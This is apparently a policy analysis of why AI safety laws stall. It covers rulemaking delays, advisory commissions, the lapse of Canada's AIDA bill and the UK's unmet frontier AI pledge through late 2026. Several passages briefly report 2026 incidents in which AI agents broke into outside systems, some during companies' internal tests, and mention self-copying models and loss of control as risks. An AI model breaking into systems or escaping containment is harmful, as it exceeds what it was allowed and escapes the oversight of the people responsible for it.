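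A law can become less effective without being changed, so the harm from waiting is easy to miss. Jacob Hacker called this process policy drift in "Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State" (2004), his study of American social programmes. He found that politicians had repealed few of them, but that the programmes protected people less well than before because jobs and families had changed and Congress had not updated the rules. For example, the federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009, but Congress had not linked it to prices, so inflation cut its value over the following decade without a vote.

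Hacker held that drift is often deliberate. Opponents of a popular programme may lack the votes to repeal it but have enough to block any update, which is easy to do in the American system. Drift can also happen because nobody noticed. AI rules could drift quickly. For example, if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, the fixed threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would miss models that the bill's sponsors wanted to cover.

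### How long agencies take to write rules

Since around 1990 many legal scholars have argued that the process by which US agencies propose rules, take comments and issue final versions has "ossified", accumulating so many requirements that agencies cannot regulate in reasonable time. They blame the courts most. In the early 1970s federal judges began to take a "hard look" at new rules, and expected agencies to explain them in detail, consider alternatives and justify any change from past practice. Agencies that fear losing in court therefore prepare longer records. The White House also reviews important rules before publication, and Congress has required further analyses. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, which is sceptical of the thesis, mentions a worker safety rule that spent three years at the White House office that conducts these reviews.

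In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested whether such examples were typical. They collected all 2,792 proposed rules on which the Department of the Interior sought comment between 1950 and 1990, and matched each to its final version. They chose Interior because its main agencies had existed throughout the period and dealt with subjects from mining to endangered species. If the thesis were right, the department should have produced fewer rules after 1975, abandoned more of its proposals and taken longer to finish the rest.

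| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |
| Finished within about 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Finished within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Time until 90% were finished | about one year | about two years |

The department's average yearly output rose by more than half between the two periods. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued over 170% more rules, largely because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it a new job, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs issued fewer. Yackee and Yackee suggest that output followed budgets and congressional attention more than procedure. Only their third prediction, a slowdown, held up, and they call it the strongest evidence of a change in rulemaking. Even so, most rules in the later period took less than a year. Rules under the Endangered Species Act were slower,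 with just under 60% finished in a year, perhaps because they were contentious or needed complex scientific evidence.

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), their earlier study of all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, also found little support for the thesis. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up at first, though the effect could fade or reverse the longer a proposal was pending.

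Richard Pierce, a law professor who had helped to develop the thesis, objects in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2014) that the Yackees began measuring too late. Agencies do much of their work before publishing a proposal, because judges expect it to be nearly final by then, and the few studies that count this earlier work put the total time at six to eight years. Pierce adds that the thesis concerns economically significant rules, those with a yearly effect of at least $100 million, and that most of Interior's rules were routine. The Yackees acknowledge that they could not count proposals that officials chose not to publish because they expected trouble.

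The two sides are partly describing different rules. The Yackees' figures are good evidence against the claim that procedure brought ordinary rulemaking to a halt. They are much weaker evidence about the hardest cases, where other evidence favours Pierce. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. An AI rule could be ordinary or hard. Requiring a handful of developers to file reports might be inexpensive and fairly quick, whereas a rule that let an agency block the release of a model would involve lawyers and economists at every stage.

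### What happens to a commission's advice

Sending a question to a panel of experts is often seen as a polite way to bury it. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama tested that view on all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006, counting only temporary advisory panels that included at least one private citizen. He called those that followed a disaster or scandal "crisis commissions", and those that Congress or the executive set up in calmer times to promote a policy "agenda commissions".

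The book reviews in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) describe two ways Tama measured a panel's influence. He checked whether the government had adopted the panel's main recommendations, fully or in part, within two years. He also asked 209 commissioners, staff members and officials in interviews to rate a panel's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median panel scored 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on women's assignments in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

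Crisis commissions had more influence than agenda commissions, and panels appointed by the executive had more than those appointed by Congress. Congressional panels take longer to set up and divide more often along party lines. A narrow task also helped, because members could agree more easily and campaign for a short list of changes. The 9/11 Commission was an exception to two of these tendencies, since Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Tama attributes most panels' influence to political credibility rather than technical knowledge. When respected people from both parties sign a unanimous report, legislators learn that its proposals are politically safe. If he is right, legislators may feel free to ignore a panel made up only of AI researchers, even if its analysis is excellent.

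Tama used case studies to address the possibility that a crisis would have produced the same reforms without a commission. In February 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a panel on the failed intelligence about Iraqi weapons, mainly to relieve pressure during his re-election campaign. It reported in March 2005, after he had won. Few people expected much from it, but within about a year the FBI had a new national security branch and the Justice Department had a new division, despite objections from inside both. Officials told Tama that the changes would not have happened without the report. The appointment looks like blame avoidance, but it still led to reform, so a politician's motive for a referral is a poor guide to its result.

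Amy Zegart was more pessimistic about such panels. In *Spying Blind* (2007) she reviewed twelve major studies of US intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before September 2001. Most of them called for similar reforms, and the agencies carried out very few. She and Tama disagree partly because they measured success differently. Tama counted the adoption of a new policy as success, whether or not the policy worked, and Erik Dahl pointed out in the roundtable that this was a rather low bar. A panel on the 1998 embassy bombings counts as a success by Tama's measure because it won money for embassy security, although it did not change how seriously the country took terrorism. Most of the 1990s studies were also not prompted by a crisis, and Tama expected such studies to achieve little.

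In "Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes" (2004), Zegart concluded that deflecting blame is only one reason presidents use commissions. Some want to build public support for a plan they already have. Others need facts that their own departments cannot or will not supply, or want rival interests to negotiate a compromise in private. Tama later added, in *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, that a commission can help a president impose changes on reluctant agencies. These different uses are a reason to judge an expert group, such as the one California's governor convened after his 2024 veto, by its task and results.

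### Deadlines and duties to respond

American commissions can only persuade. Threat Beat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* notes that neither Congress nor the executive has to follow up their recommendations. British public inquiries have the same weakness. The Inquiries Act 2005 lets them compel witnesses to give evidence but does not oblige the government to answer or carry out their recommendations. In *How Public Inquiries Can Lead to Change* (2017), the Institute for Government counted 68 inquiries since 1990 and found that select committees had fully followed up only six. Nobody could say with confidence what share of the recommendations ministers had implemented, because nobody was responsible for tracking them.

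In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor what governments do with inquiry reports. In February 2025 the government promised a public record of recommendations made since 2024. These measures would make inaction easier to see but would not prevent it.

A government can also meet a duty to reply while putting off the decision. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people. Four years later the coroner recommended that ministers review the official guidance on fire safety in buildings. The law required a response within 56 days. Eric Pickles, the minister responsible, replied on time and promised a new edition of the guidance in 2016–17, but the coroner had no power to enforce that date. The government had still not published the new edition when the fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people in June 2017.

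Deadlines work better when missing them hurts the people who have to decide. In 1983 a commission led by Alan Greenspan helped to break a deadlock over Social Security, the US public pension system. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Still Time for a Bipartisan Fiscal Commission* (2026), the system's trust funds were within months of being unable to pay benefits. The organisation campaigns for a new commission and chose an example that favours its case, but missed pension payments would have hurt both parties politically, and both knew when the shortfall would begin.

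Brookings (2018) distinguishes commissions that only advise from those that form part of the decision. The clearest example of the second type is the panels that chose which American military bases to close. Under a 1990 law, the President and Congress could accept or reject a panel's list but not amend it, and the closures went ahead unless Congress voted them down within a fixed period, which it never did. Most members already agreed that the country had too many bases and mainly wanted to avoid choosing which towns would lose one. Legislators have reached no such agreement about frontier AI, so they have less reason to bind themselves in this way.

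## Canada: a bill that lapsed when Parliament was prorogued

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce risks, keep records and disclose key information, or face fines and criminal charges. The House of Commons approved it in principle in April 2023 and sent it to a committee, which had not reached the AI provisions when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

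### Three laws in one bill

AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27. The other two parts would have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses and set up a tribunal to handle penalties and appeals under the new law. The government had already tried to reform privacy law with Bill C-11, which lapsed in 2021, but AIDA had no predecessor. According to the law firm McInnes Cooper (2025), many people were surprised to find it in a privacy bill, and many objected that the government had not significantly consulted industry or civil society beforehand.

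In November 2022 the House leader of the New Democratic Party (NDP), supported by the Conservatives, asked the Speaker to let members vote separately on AIDA, the AI part of the bill. The government replied that all three parts belonged together because they protected personal information, including from risks created by AI. The Speaker found only one cross-reference between AIDA and the rest of the bill, a shared definition of personal information, and granted a separate vote (openparliament.ca, 2022). But the rule he applied did not let him split the bill, so one committee would still have to study all of it. Elizabeth May, a Green MP, told the House that this was not "good enough" because the committee might be unable to concentrate on AI (openparliament.ca, 2022).

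The votes took place on 24 April 2023. The official record of the bill, Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), lists the results as 205 to 109 for the privacy parts and 203 to 112 for AIDA. Conservatives unsuccessfully proposed dividing the bill again that June.

Businesses also disliked combining privacy reform with AI regulation in one bill. In October 2023, a vice-president of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce told IT World Canada that companies strongly supported passing the privacy reform quickly (*Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*). She expected the difficulty of regulating AI to keep delaying it, since five of the government's eight planned amendments concerned AIDA.

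### A central term left for later

Most of AIDA's duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, but the original bill did not define that term, as the law firm Cassels pointed out. The cabinet would have defined it later by regulation. Members of Parliament therefore approved the duties in principle without knowing which companies would have to carry them out.

Rick Perkins, a Conservative on the committee, complained that the bill amounted to "Trust us; we'll do it all in regulation", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The government had a reason to rely on regulation, since a definition written into the act could soon be out of date and only Parliament could change it. The European Union also left many details to later rules, but its AI Act lists high-risk uses in the law itself.

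AIDA would also have given most enforcement powers to the minister of innovation, whose department is responsible for helping the industry grow. Critics saw this as a conflict of interest. Because of the missing definition, the same department would have drafted the rules, enforced them and promoted the companies subject to them.

### Major amendments after second reading

The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, opened the committee's hearings on 26 September 2023 by describing amendments he planned to make. The Hill Times reported that he gave members no written text and at first said they would not get it until they began voting on clauses. Two days later, just after the Privacy Commissioner finished his opening remarks, opposition members stopped the hearing and passed a motion demanding the amendments, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on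 privacy, AI bills* (2023).

The committee received the privacy amendments in October and the AI amendments on 28 November, seven months after the House approved the bill in principle. Witnesses who testified about AIDA before then were commenting on a text the government had already said it would change.

The amendments, which the minister's department published as ISED (2023), would have filled the main gap in the bill. A system would count as high-impact if its intended uses included any of the following:

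- decisions about employment;
- decisions about who receives a service and at what price;
- identifying people by their biometric data, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind;
- moderating or ranking content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies;
- police work.

The cabinet could change this list, but only after considering set criteria, such as how severe the harm could be and whether other laws already covered it. An AI and Data Commissioner would take over the minister's investigative powers and could enter premises and test systems. But the Commissioner would remain inside the department, and the minister would still decide whether to order a company to fix a problem.

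Another amendment created duties for general-purpose systems, which the original bill had not covered as a separate group. Before first releasing such a system, a company would have to assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause, put safeguards in place and test whether they worked. A qualified outsider would then check that the company had done so. If a later change created new risks or weakened the safeguards, the changed system would count as a new one. Whoever ran the system would have to report serious incidents.

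This was a form of pre-deployment testing with an independent audit, and it applied to general-purpose systems of any size. A frontier developer and a small company with a simple chatbot would have had the same basic duties, although regulations could have set different requirements for different types of system. Companies would not have had to show compliance during research and development, so an accident in internal tests, like several of the AI break-ins of 2026, would probably have fallen outside the act unless the model was already on the market.

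### What supporters and critics said

Champagne wrote in his letter to the committee that if Parliament did not pass AIDA, AI would stay unregulated in Canada "for many more years", and it would be hard to change people's expectations once the technology was everywhere. He also thought that uncertainty about future rules would deter investors.

Some witnesses wanted the committee to amend the bill and pass it. One, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, called the list of high-impact uses "a good start" but found its definitions rather broad and the part on general-purpose systems more troublesome. The Toronto AI developer Cohere also wanted changes. Its head of public policy, Melika Carroll, wrote that AIDA would class considerably more systems as high-impact than the European Union classed as high-risk.

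Others wanted the government to start again. Civil liberties groups asked it to withdraw, rework and reintroduce the AI part of the bill, according to The Hill Times. The Canadian Labour Congress said the act should be "reconceived" around human, labour and privacy rights. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) quotes this and other submissions to the committee. The Assembly of First Nations warned that the government would probably face a lawsuit for failing to consult First Nations. The Canadian Union of Public Employees asked for more time to study the amendments, but still considered the bill "deeply flawed".

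Attard-Frost, a critic of AIDA, argues that the government drafted it largely behind closed doors with selected industry representatives. But critics disagreed on how to fix the act. Cohere thought it covered too much, while unions and human rights groups thought it protected people too little, so an amendment that satisfied one side could easily have alienated the other.

### Thirty-four committee meetings

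The House of Commons industry committee received the bill in April 2023 but did not begin work on it until late September. Parliament's record lists 34 meetings on C-27 over the next twelve months.

| Stage | Dates | Meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 26 September 2023 to 14 February 2024 | 21 | The committee heard witnesses and obtained the text of the amendments. |
| Clause-by-clause study | 8 April to 29 May 2024 | 10 | Members disagreed over the privacy provisions and paused for the summer. |
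| Study resumed | 19 to 26 September 2024 | 3 | The committee was still on clause 2. |
| Other business | October 2024 to January 2025 | 0 | The committee studied credit cards, among other subjects. |

Attard-Frost counts 137 witnesses and 113 written briefs. The law firm Gowling WLG counts 69 witnesses in its *Bill C-27 timeline of developments*, published on Mondaq, and sorts them into officials, scholars, lawyers and industry. The lower count may omit some witnesses, because it has no category for civil society, and IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, reported that six civil society groups testified in a single week.

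Clause 2 contained the whole of the new privacy act, while AIDA was in clause 39. In May 2024 committee members discussed the definition of sensitive data, then deadlocked over the proposed tribunal. A Conservative amendment would have removed the tribunal so that the Privacy Commissioner could impose penalties directly. By November the committee had considered only eleven amendments, eight of them Conservative.

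Each side accused the other of causing the delay. In a motion recorded in the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for 26 September, Perkins alleged that Liberal members had filibustered five of the ten spring meetings. He also blamed Champagne for the year the bill waited before reaching the committee. The committee let him withdraw the motion, but agreed that its chair should write to the minister and urge him to be more careful in his public comments about its work. Another member, quoted on openparliament.ca, denied that there had been a filibuster. The member said that the committee had reached an impasse on the tribunal and had agreed to study something else while members negotiated in private.

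Three days earlier, according to the House of Commons minutes, the committee had agreed to spend two weeks on credit card practices and return to C-27 on 21 October without further interruption, "unless otherwise determined by the committee". Perkins had added that condition. The committee never went back to the bill, and in November it confirmed that the pause would last until at least February 2025.

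The committee had time for other business, which suggests that it chose to leave the bill waiting. It's less clear that members were avoiding a decision on AI, because the immediate obstacle was a dispute over who should impose privacy fines. By then the privacy reform was holding up the AI rules, the reverse of what the Chamber of Commerce had feared. Ministers could not force the bill through, because the opposition parties together could outvote the Liberals on the committee. But AIDA might well have stalled later even without the dispute over fines, since the parties also disagreed about the act itself.

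### How prorogation ended the bill

A Canadian prime minister can end a session of Parliament by advising the Governor General, the monarch's representative, to prorogue it. The House of Commons does not vote on this. On 6 January 2025, as he announced his resignation, Justin Trudeau asked for a prorogation until 24 March, and the Governor General agreed. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains that this ended C-27 and every other pending government bill. AIDA, which was part of C-27, therefore lapsed without members voting on whether to end it.

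The House could still have reinstated C-27 once Parliament returned. But on 23 March, the day before members were due back, the government called an election for 28 April, according to Wagner (2025). The dissolution removed that option, and any new version would have to start at first reading.

Attard-Frost attributes the failure to the bill's vague scope, the lack of public participation and the collapse of the government. The first two help to explain why the bill moved slowly, but not why it lapsed when it did. The same prorogation also ended the privacy reform, which had strong support from business. A crisis in the Liberal Party determined the timing, and AIDA was vulnerable because it was still in Parliament after two and a half years.

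### Canada after AIDA

Some voluntary measures were already in place. On 27 September 2023, the day after he first appeared before the committee, Champagne announced a code of conduct for developers and managers of advanced generative AI systems. Companies that signed it promised to assess risks, test their systems for weaknesses and publish information about what the systems could do. The government presented the code as a temporary measure until AIDA took effect. In November 2024 it also opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. The institute researches AI risks but cannot require companies to submit models for testing.

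Before the election, Attard-Frost expected the Conservatives to win and to prefer economic growth and narrow rules to a general AI law. The Liberals won, but they took much the same approach. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, soon said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and would not bring AIDA back in its old form. In an interview published in July 2026, he emphasised wider use of AI and Canadian alternatives to foreign technology (Nichols, 2026, *Q&A*).

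The government published a national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. It contains no plan for a comprehensive AI law, according to Mondaq's *A Framework Without A Rulebook* (2026), and relies on industry standards and narrower laws for particular risks. Two bills followed within days. CityNews' *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026) describes them:

- Bill C-34 would bar children under 16 from many social media platforms. It would also require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a procedure for users in crisis.
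- Bill C-36 would reform privacy law and make organisations explain their use of automated systems in significant decisions about people. Fines could reach C$25 million or 5% of global revenue.

Both bills deal mainly with harm to individual users. The 2023 amendments would have gone further by making developers test the safeguards on every general-purpose system before its release. This time the government separated privacy from AI regulation, as the opposition and the Chamber of Commerce had wanted. But C-36 is its third attempt at the privacy reform, and officials expect setting up the regulator that would enforce both bills to take 18 months. CityNews' *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026) reports that, as a result, rules on using personal data to set individual prices probably won't take effect before 2028.

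Parliament also returned to AI in the spring of 2026, when the industry committee held a new series of meetings on it. The meetings were part of a study of "opportunities, risks, and regulation" in strategic industries, according to openparliament.ca's *Industry and Technology* listing.

The federal budget of 5 November 2026 focused on investment. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) lists support for 500 megawatts of computing capacity and up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere. The stake would give the government a financial interest in a company it might later have to regulate, a more serious conflict of interest than the one critics saw in AIDA. The budget also mentions C$150 million for LawZero, a Montreal organisation that works on safer AI, with a further €100 million from Germany.

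In September, during the disclosures about AI break-ins, Solomon said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). In November he again expressed concern about the most advanced systems and said the safety of Canadians was the government's first priority (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). Canada still had no general federal law on AI, three years after Champagne told the committee it was "pivotal" to pass one.

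## The United Kingdom: a promised frontier AI law that was never introduced

Labour won the British general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026, it had not introduced a bill to create them, under either Keir Starmer or his successor, Andy Burnham. While Canadian MPs had a bill to debate, Britain had only ministers' statements about a future law and other people's proposals for what it should contain.

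### Existing regulators instead of a new law

The Conservative government before Labour had decided against legislating. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, ministers had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy by 2022. They told existing regulators to oversee uses of AI with a light touch, and avoided regulating the technology itself. A 2023 white paper kept this approach, leaving responsibility with the country's 90 or so regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which deals with AI systems that process personal data.

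Sector regulators know their fields, so they can probably judge a medical tool or a lending model better than a general AI authority could. But developers train frontier models before anyone has chosen a particular use for them, and at that stage no sector's regulator is clearly in charge. In New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025), Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, described this reliance on sector regulators as a "wait-and-see stop-gap" that was always supposed to lead to new measures.

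### A promise that became less definite

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" at the frontier of AI development. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers, without committing them to a particular bill or date.

Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article from March 2026, mentions earlier talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, neither of which had appeared. The article predicts that the next King's Speech, expected in May 2026, will contain no AI bill.

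Peter Kyle, the technology secretary for Labour's first year, often spoke as if he agreed with the campaigners. He warned that losing control of advanced AI systems would be "catastrophic", and in June 2025 at London Tech Week he repeated the commitment to legislate. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* noted that he had still not published a consultation when he left the job that September.

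More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties called for binding rules in December 2025, in a campaign run by the advocacy group ControlAI. The technology department replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep up with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of regulation instead attributed the lack of such rules to "competing priorities".

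The same month, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered a written question about AI systems that might escape human control. He agreed that the possibility "warrants close attention" and described the role of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's model-testing body, as building an evidence base (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Gathering evidence is a fair reason to wait, but he did not say what findings would lead to a law or by what date the government would decide.

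The expected law also grew in scope. The manifesto promised rules for a handful of companies, but by 2026 members of the House of Lords were complaining about the absence of "comprehensive AI legislation", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Computer Weekly listed four subjects on which the government had indicated that it needed new primary legislation: frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab scheme. If a single bill covered all four, a dispute over one could hold up the others, much as a dispute over privacy fines held up Canada's AI rules. In the UK, the two Houses had already sent the Data (Use and Access) Bill back and forth over AI and copyright, even though the bill was not mainly about AI.

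In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, a less charitable account in the left-wing magazine Chartist, Hansen argues that Starmer's government abandoned the pledge for a weaker "Regulating for Growth" Bill and that American technology companies shaped its policy. The government did court those companies, and signed a technology deal with President Trump. But that doesn't show that anyone asked ministers to drop the frontier bill, or that ministers dropped it because they were asked.

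### What AISI can and cannot require

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, the year of the Bletchley Park summit. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and described its staff as scientists who study the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control. Bias and freedom of speech are outside its remit. The institute employs over a hundred technical experts, and its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press (2026).

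OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have voluntary agreements that let AISI examine their models before release. Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Early access lets the institute warn the company and the government about a dangerous ability before the public can use the model.

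AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, make a developer fix a fault or delay a release. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Asked about the report in the House of Commons, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help reduce them. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Neither Burnham nor the Cabinet Office, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, explained why AISI did not have the Anthropic model.

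A month earlier, Narayan had said ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. A leading company withholding its newest model from the testers looks like the kind of failure he meant. But he had not said what would count as failure, so the government could keep relying on voluntary arrangements without breaking its word.

ControlAI says the government had already promised to make AISI a statutory body, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy launched in January 2025. The group wants a regulator that would license frontier developers and prohibit certain capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission. The LabourList article also proposes AISI as the regulator. Others would keep testing separate from enforcement. One practical argument for this is that a company may show less to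 scientists who can punish it for what they find.

### A new prime minister abolishes the technology department

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology within a week. Sunak had created it three years earlier to give technology its own representation in Cabinet. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the government moved several AI functions into a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Narayan, promoted to AI minister, would attend Cabinet without being a full member. The government argued that technology is part of all industry and public services and should not sit in a separate department.

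Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress among the old department's faults. But replacing it took time, and in September ministers admitted that they still had not decided where parts of it would go, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). A government bill needs officials to work out the policy and a minister to take it through Parliament, so the upheaval probably made a quick frontier AI bill less likely. The upheaval doesn't explain why the department produced no bill in the previous two years, when it was intact.

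Burnham's priorities were the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. He later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister who would attend Cabinet, and that he was relieved he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. This fits Kingdon's account of limited attention better than a theory of deliberate suppression, because a prime minister who doubts that he needs an AI minister is unlikely to give an AI bill much parliamentary time.

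### The kill switch and the superintelligence bill

After the summer's disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems, parliamentarians stopped waiting for the government to propose legislation and put forward their own. The government rejected the Lords' kill-switch amendments in September, mainly because a British shutdown would not stop development or misuse abroad. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that the government also said companies have a clear responsibility to develop their products safely, and that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the amendments would have changed, will strengthen the defences of public services and data centres.

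The first argument is persuasive when a company runs a model on servers in another country, but less so for models running in British data centres, which a minister could order to close. The responsibility that the government attributed to companies is also hard to enforce without a law setting out what a frontier developer must do.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his private member's bill to ban superintelligence in the same month. According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to the UK's security. Ministers could monitor and restrict its "precursors", and the UK would seek an international coalition for a worldwide ban. Defining superintelligence by the harm it could cause avoids a computing threshold that could go out of date. But the definition might also cover a fairly ordinary model that is good at hacking, since a serious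 attack on the power grid would damage national security too.

The Commons listed the bill for its second reading on 13 November. It had no government backing, and private members' bills seldom become law, so Mondaq expected it to make little further progress. Parliament had little else on AI safety to consider, and the same commentary called the bill arguably the most significant UK legislative move on the subject to date.

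### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

Narayan told an audience at the Labour conference that autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

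John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. A developer that copies other material risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Gregor Schmid of the firm Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed that Stability had copied its pictures for training, but dropped the claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

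The case also exposes a larger problem with Narayan's argument. A copyright rule that applies to training in Britain does not cover a model trained in California and sold to British customers, and most of the models that worry Parliament are American. A lack of data centres in Britain is not a legal barrier either, particularly when the government is encouraging companies to build them.

His speech at Imperial College London on 12 October was more open to legislation. He said the country was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, gave the example of the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the state employed people who could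 enforce them.

The comparison supports his case for expertise, which AISI has plenty of. But the Factory Act of 1833 also gave inspectors a legal right to enter factories. AISI has no equivalent right, so the same history could be used to argue for a bill.

### Two committees ask for a law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers chaired by Sobel, called for an AI bill on 14 September. Its main complaint was that the laws that could apply to AI focus on the people who use a system and neglect those who design it. Regulators also lack the power to test systems before release. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* lists the committee's proposals, including stricter duties for riskier systems, transparency at every stage of development, a ban on uses incompatible with human rights and a single AI regulator. Such a bill would be a general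 law like the European Union's AI Act, and much wider than the manifesto pledge.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused more closely on frontier developers. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day. It then heard from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

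In its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, published on 18 November, the committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The companies had assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met that threshold. A summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, lists the ten weaknesses the committee found in the country's safeguards. The right-hand column below gives the evidence or circumstances behind each.

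| Weakness | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Companies choose their own thresholds, which differ. |
| No statutory power to access models | AISI sees what developers agree to share. |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Outside evaluators have no guaranteed access. |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Some of the year's break-ins began in companies' own tests. |
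| No compulsory safety assessment before a high-risk system is deployed | Testing before release is voluntary. |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Reporting arrangements are fragmented. |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | The government has refused a last-resort shutdown power. |
| Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Nobody can reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely. |
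| Inadequate liability and routes to redress | Responsibility is unclear along the supply chain. |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Contracts and financial penalties discourage staff from speaking out. |

Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Developers would have to support their safety claims with evidence, and a significant change to a system would trigger a new assessment.

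Unlike Canada's amended bill, which exempted research and development from its main duties, this scheme would apply while a model is still in the laboratory, so it would cover accidents in internal tests. But the committee left ministers to decide which harms are unacceptable, which is the first item in the table and the hardest. Until they do, a regulator has no agreed standard for stopping a release.

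The government by convention answers a select committee's report within about two months, so its silence in early December was not yet a sign that it was avoiding the report. By then it had two quite different proposed laws to consider, one covering AI in general and the other aimed at the most dangerous systems.

### Ministers' reasons and the replies to them

Ministers have defended the lack of a law mostly by citing flexibility, growth, the existing regulators and the need for international agreement. Narayan said in August that he cared about safe outcomes and did not want to commit to a single regulatory mechanism. Several months earlier, according to Computer Weekly, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, had warned that wait-and-see becomes "whack-a-mole", with the government chasing one harm after another. A statute can go out of date,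 but the committee's scheme is one way to address that, since an act can create the duty and let a regulator revise the tests.

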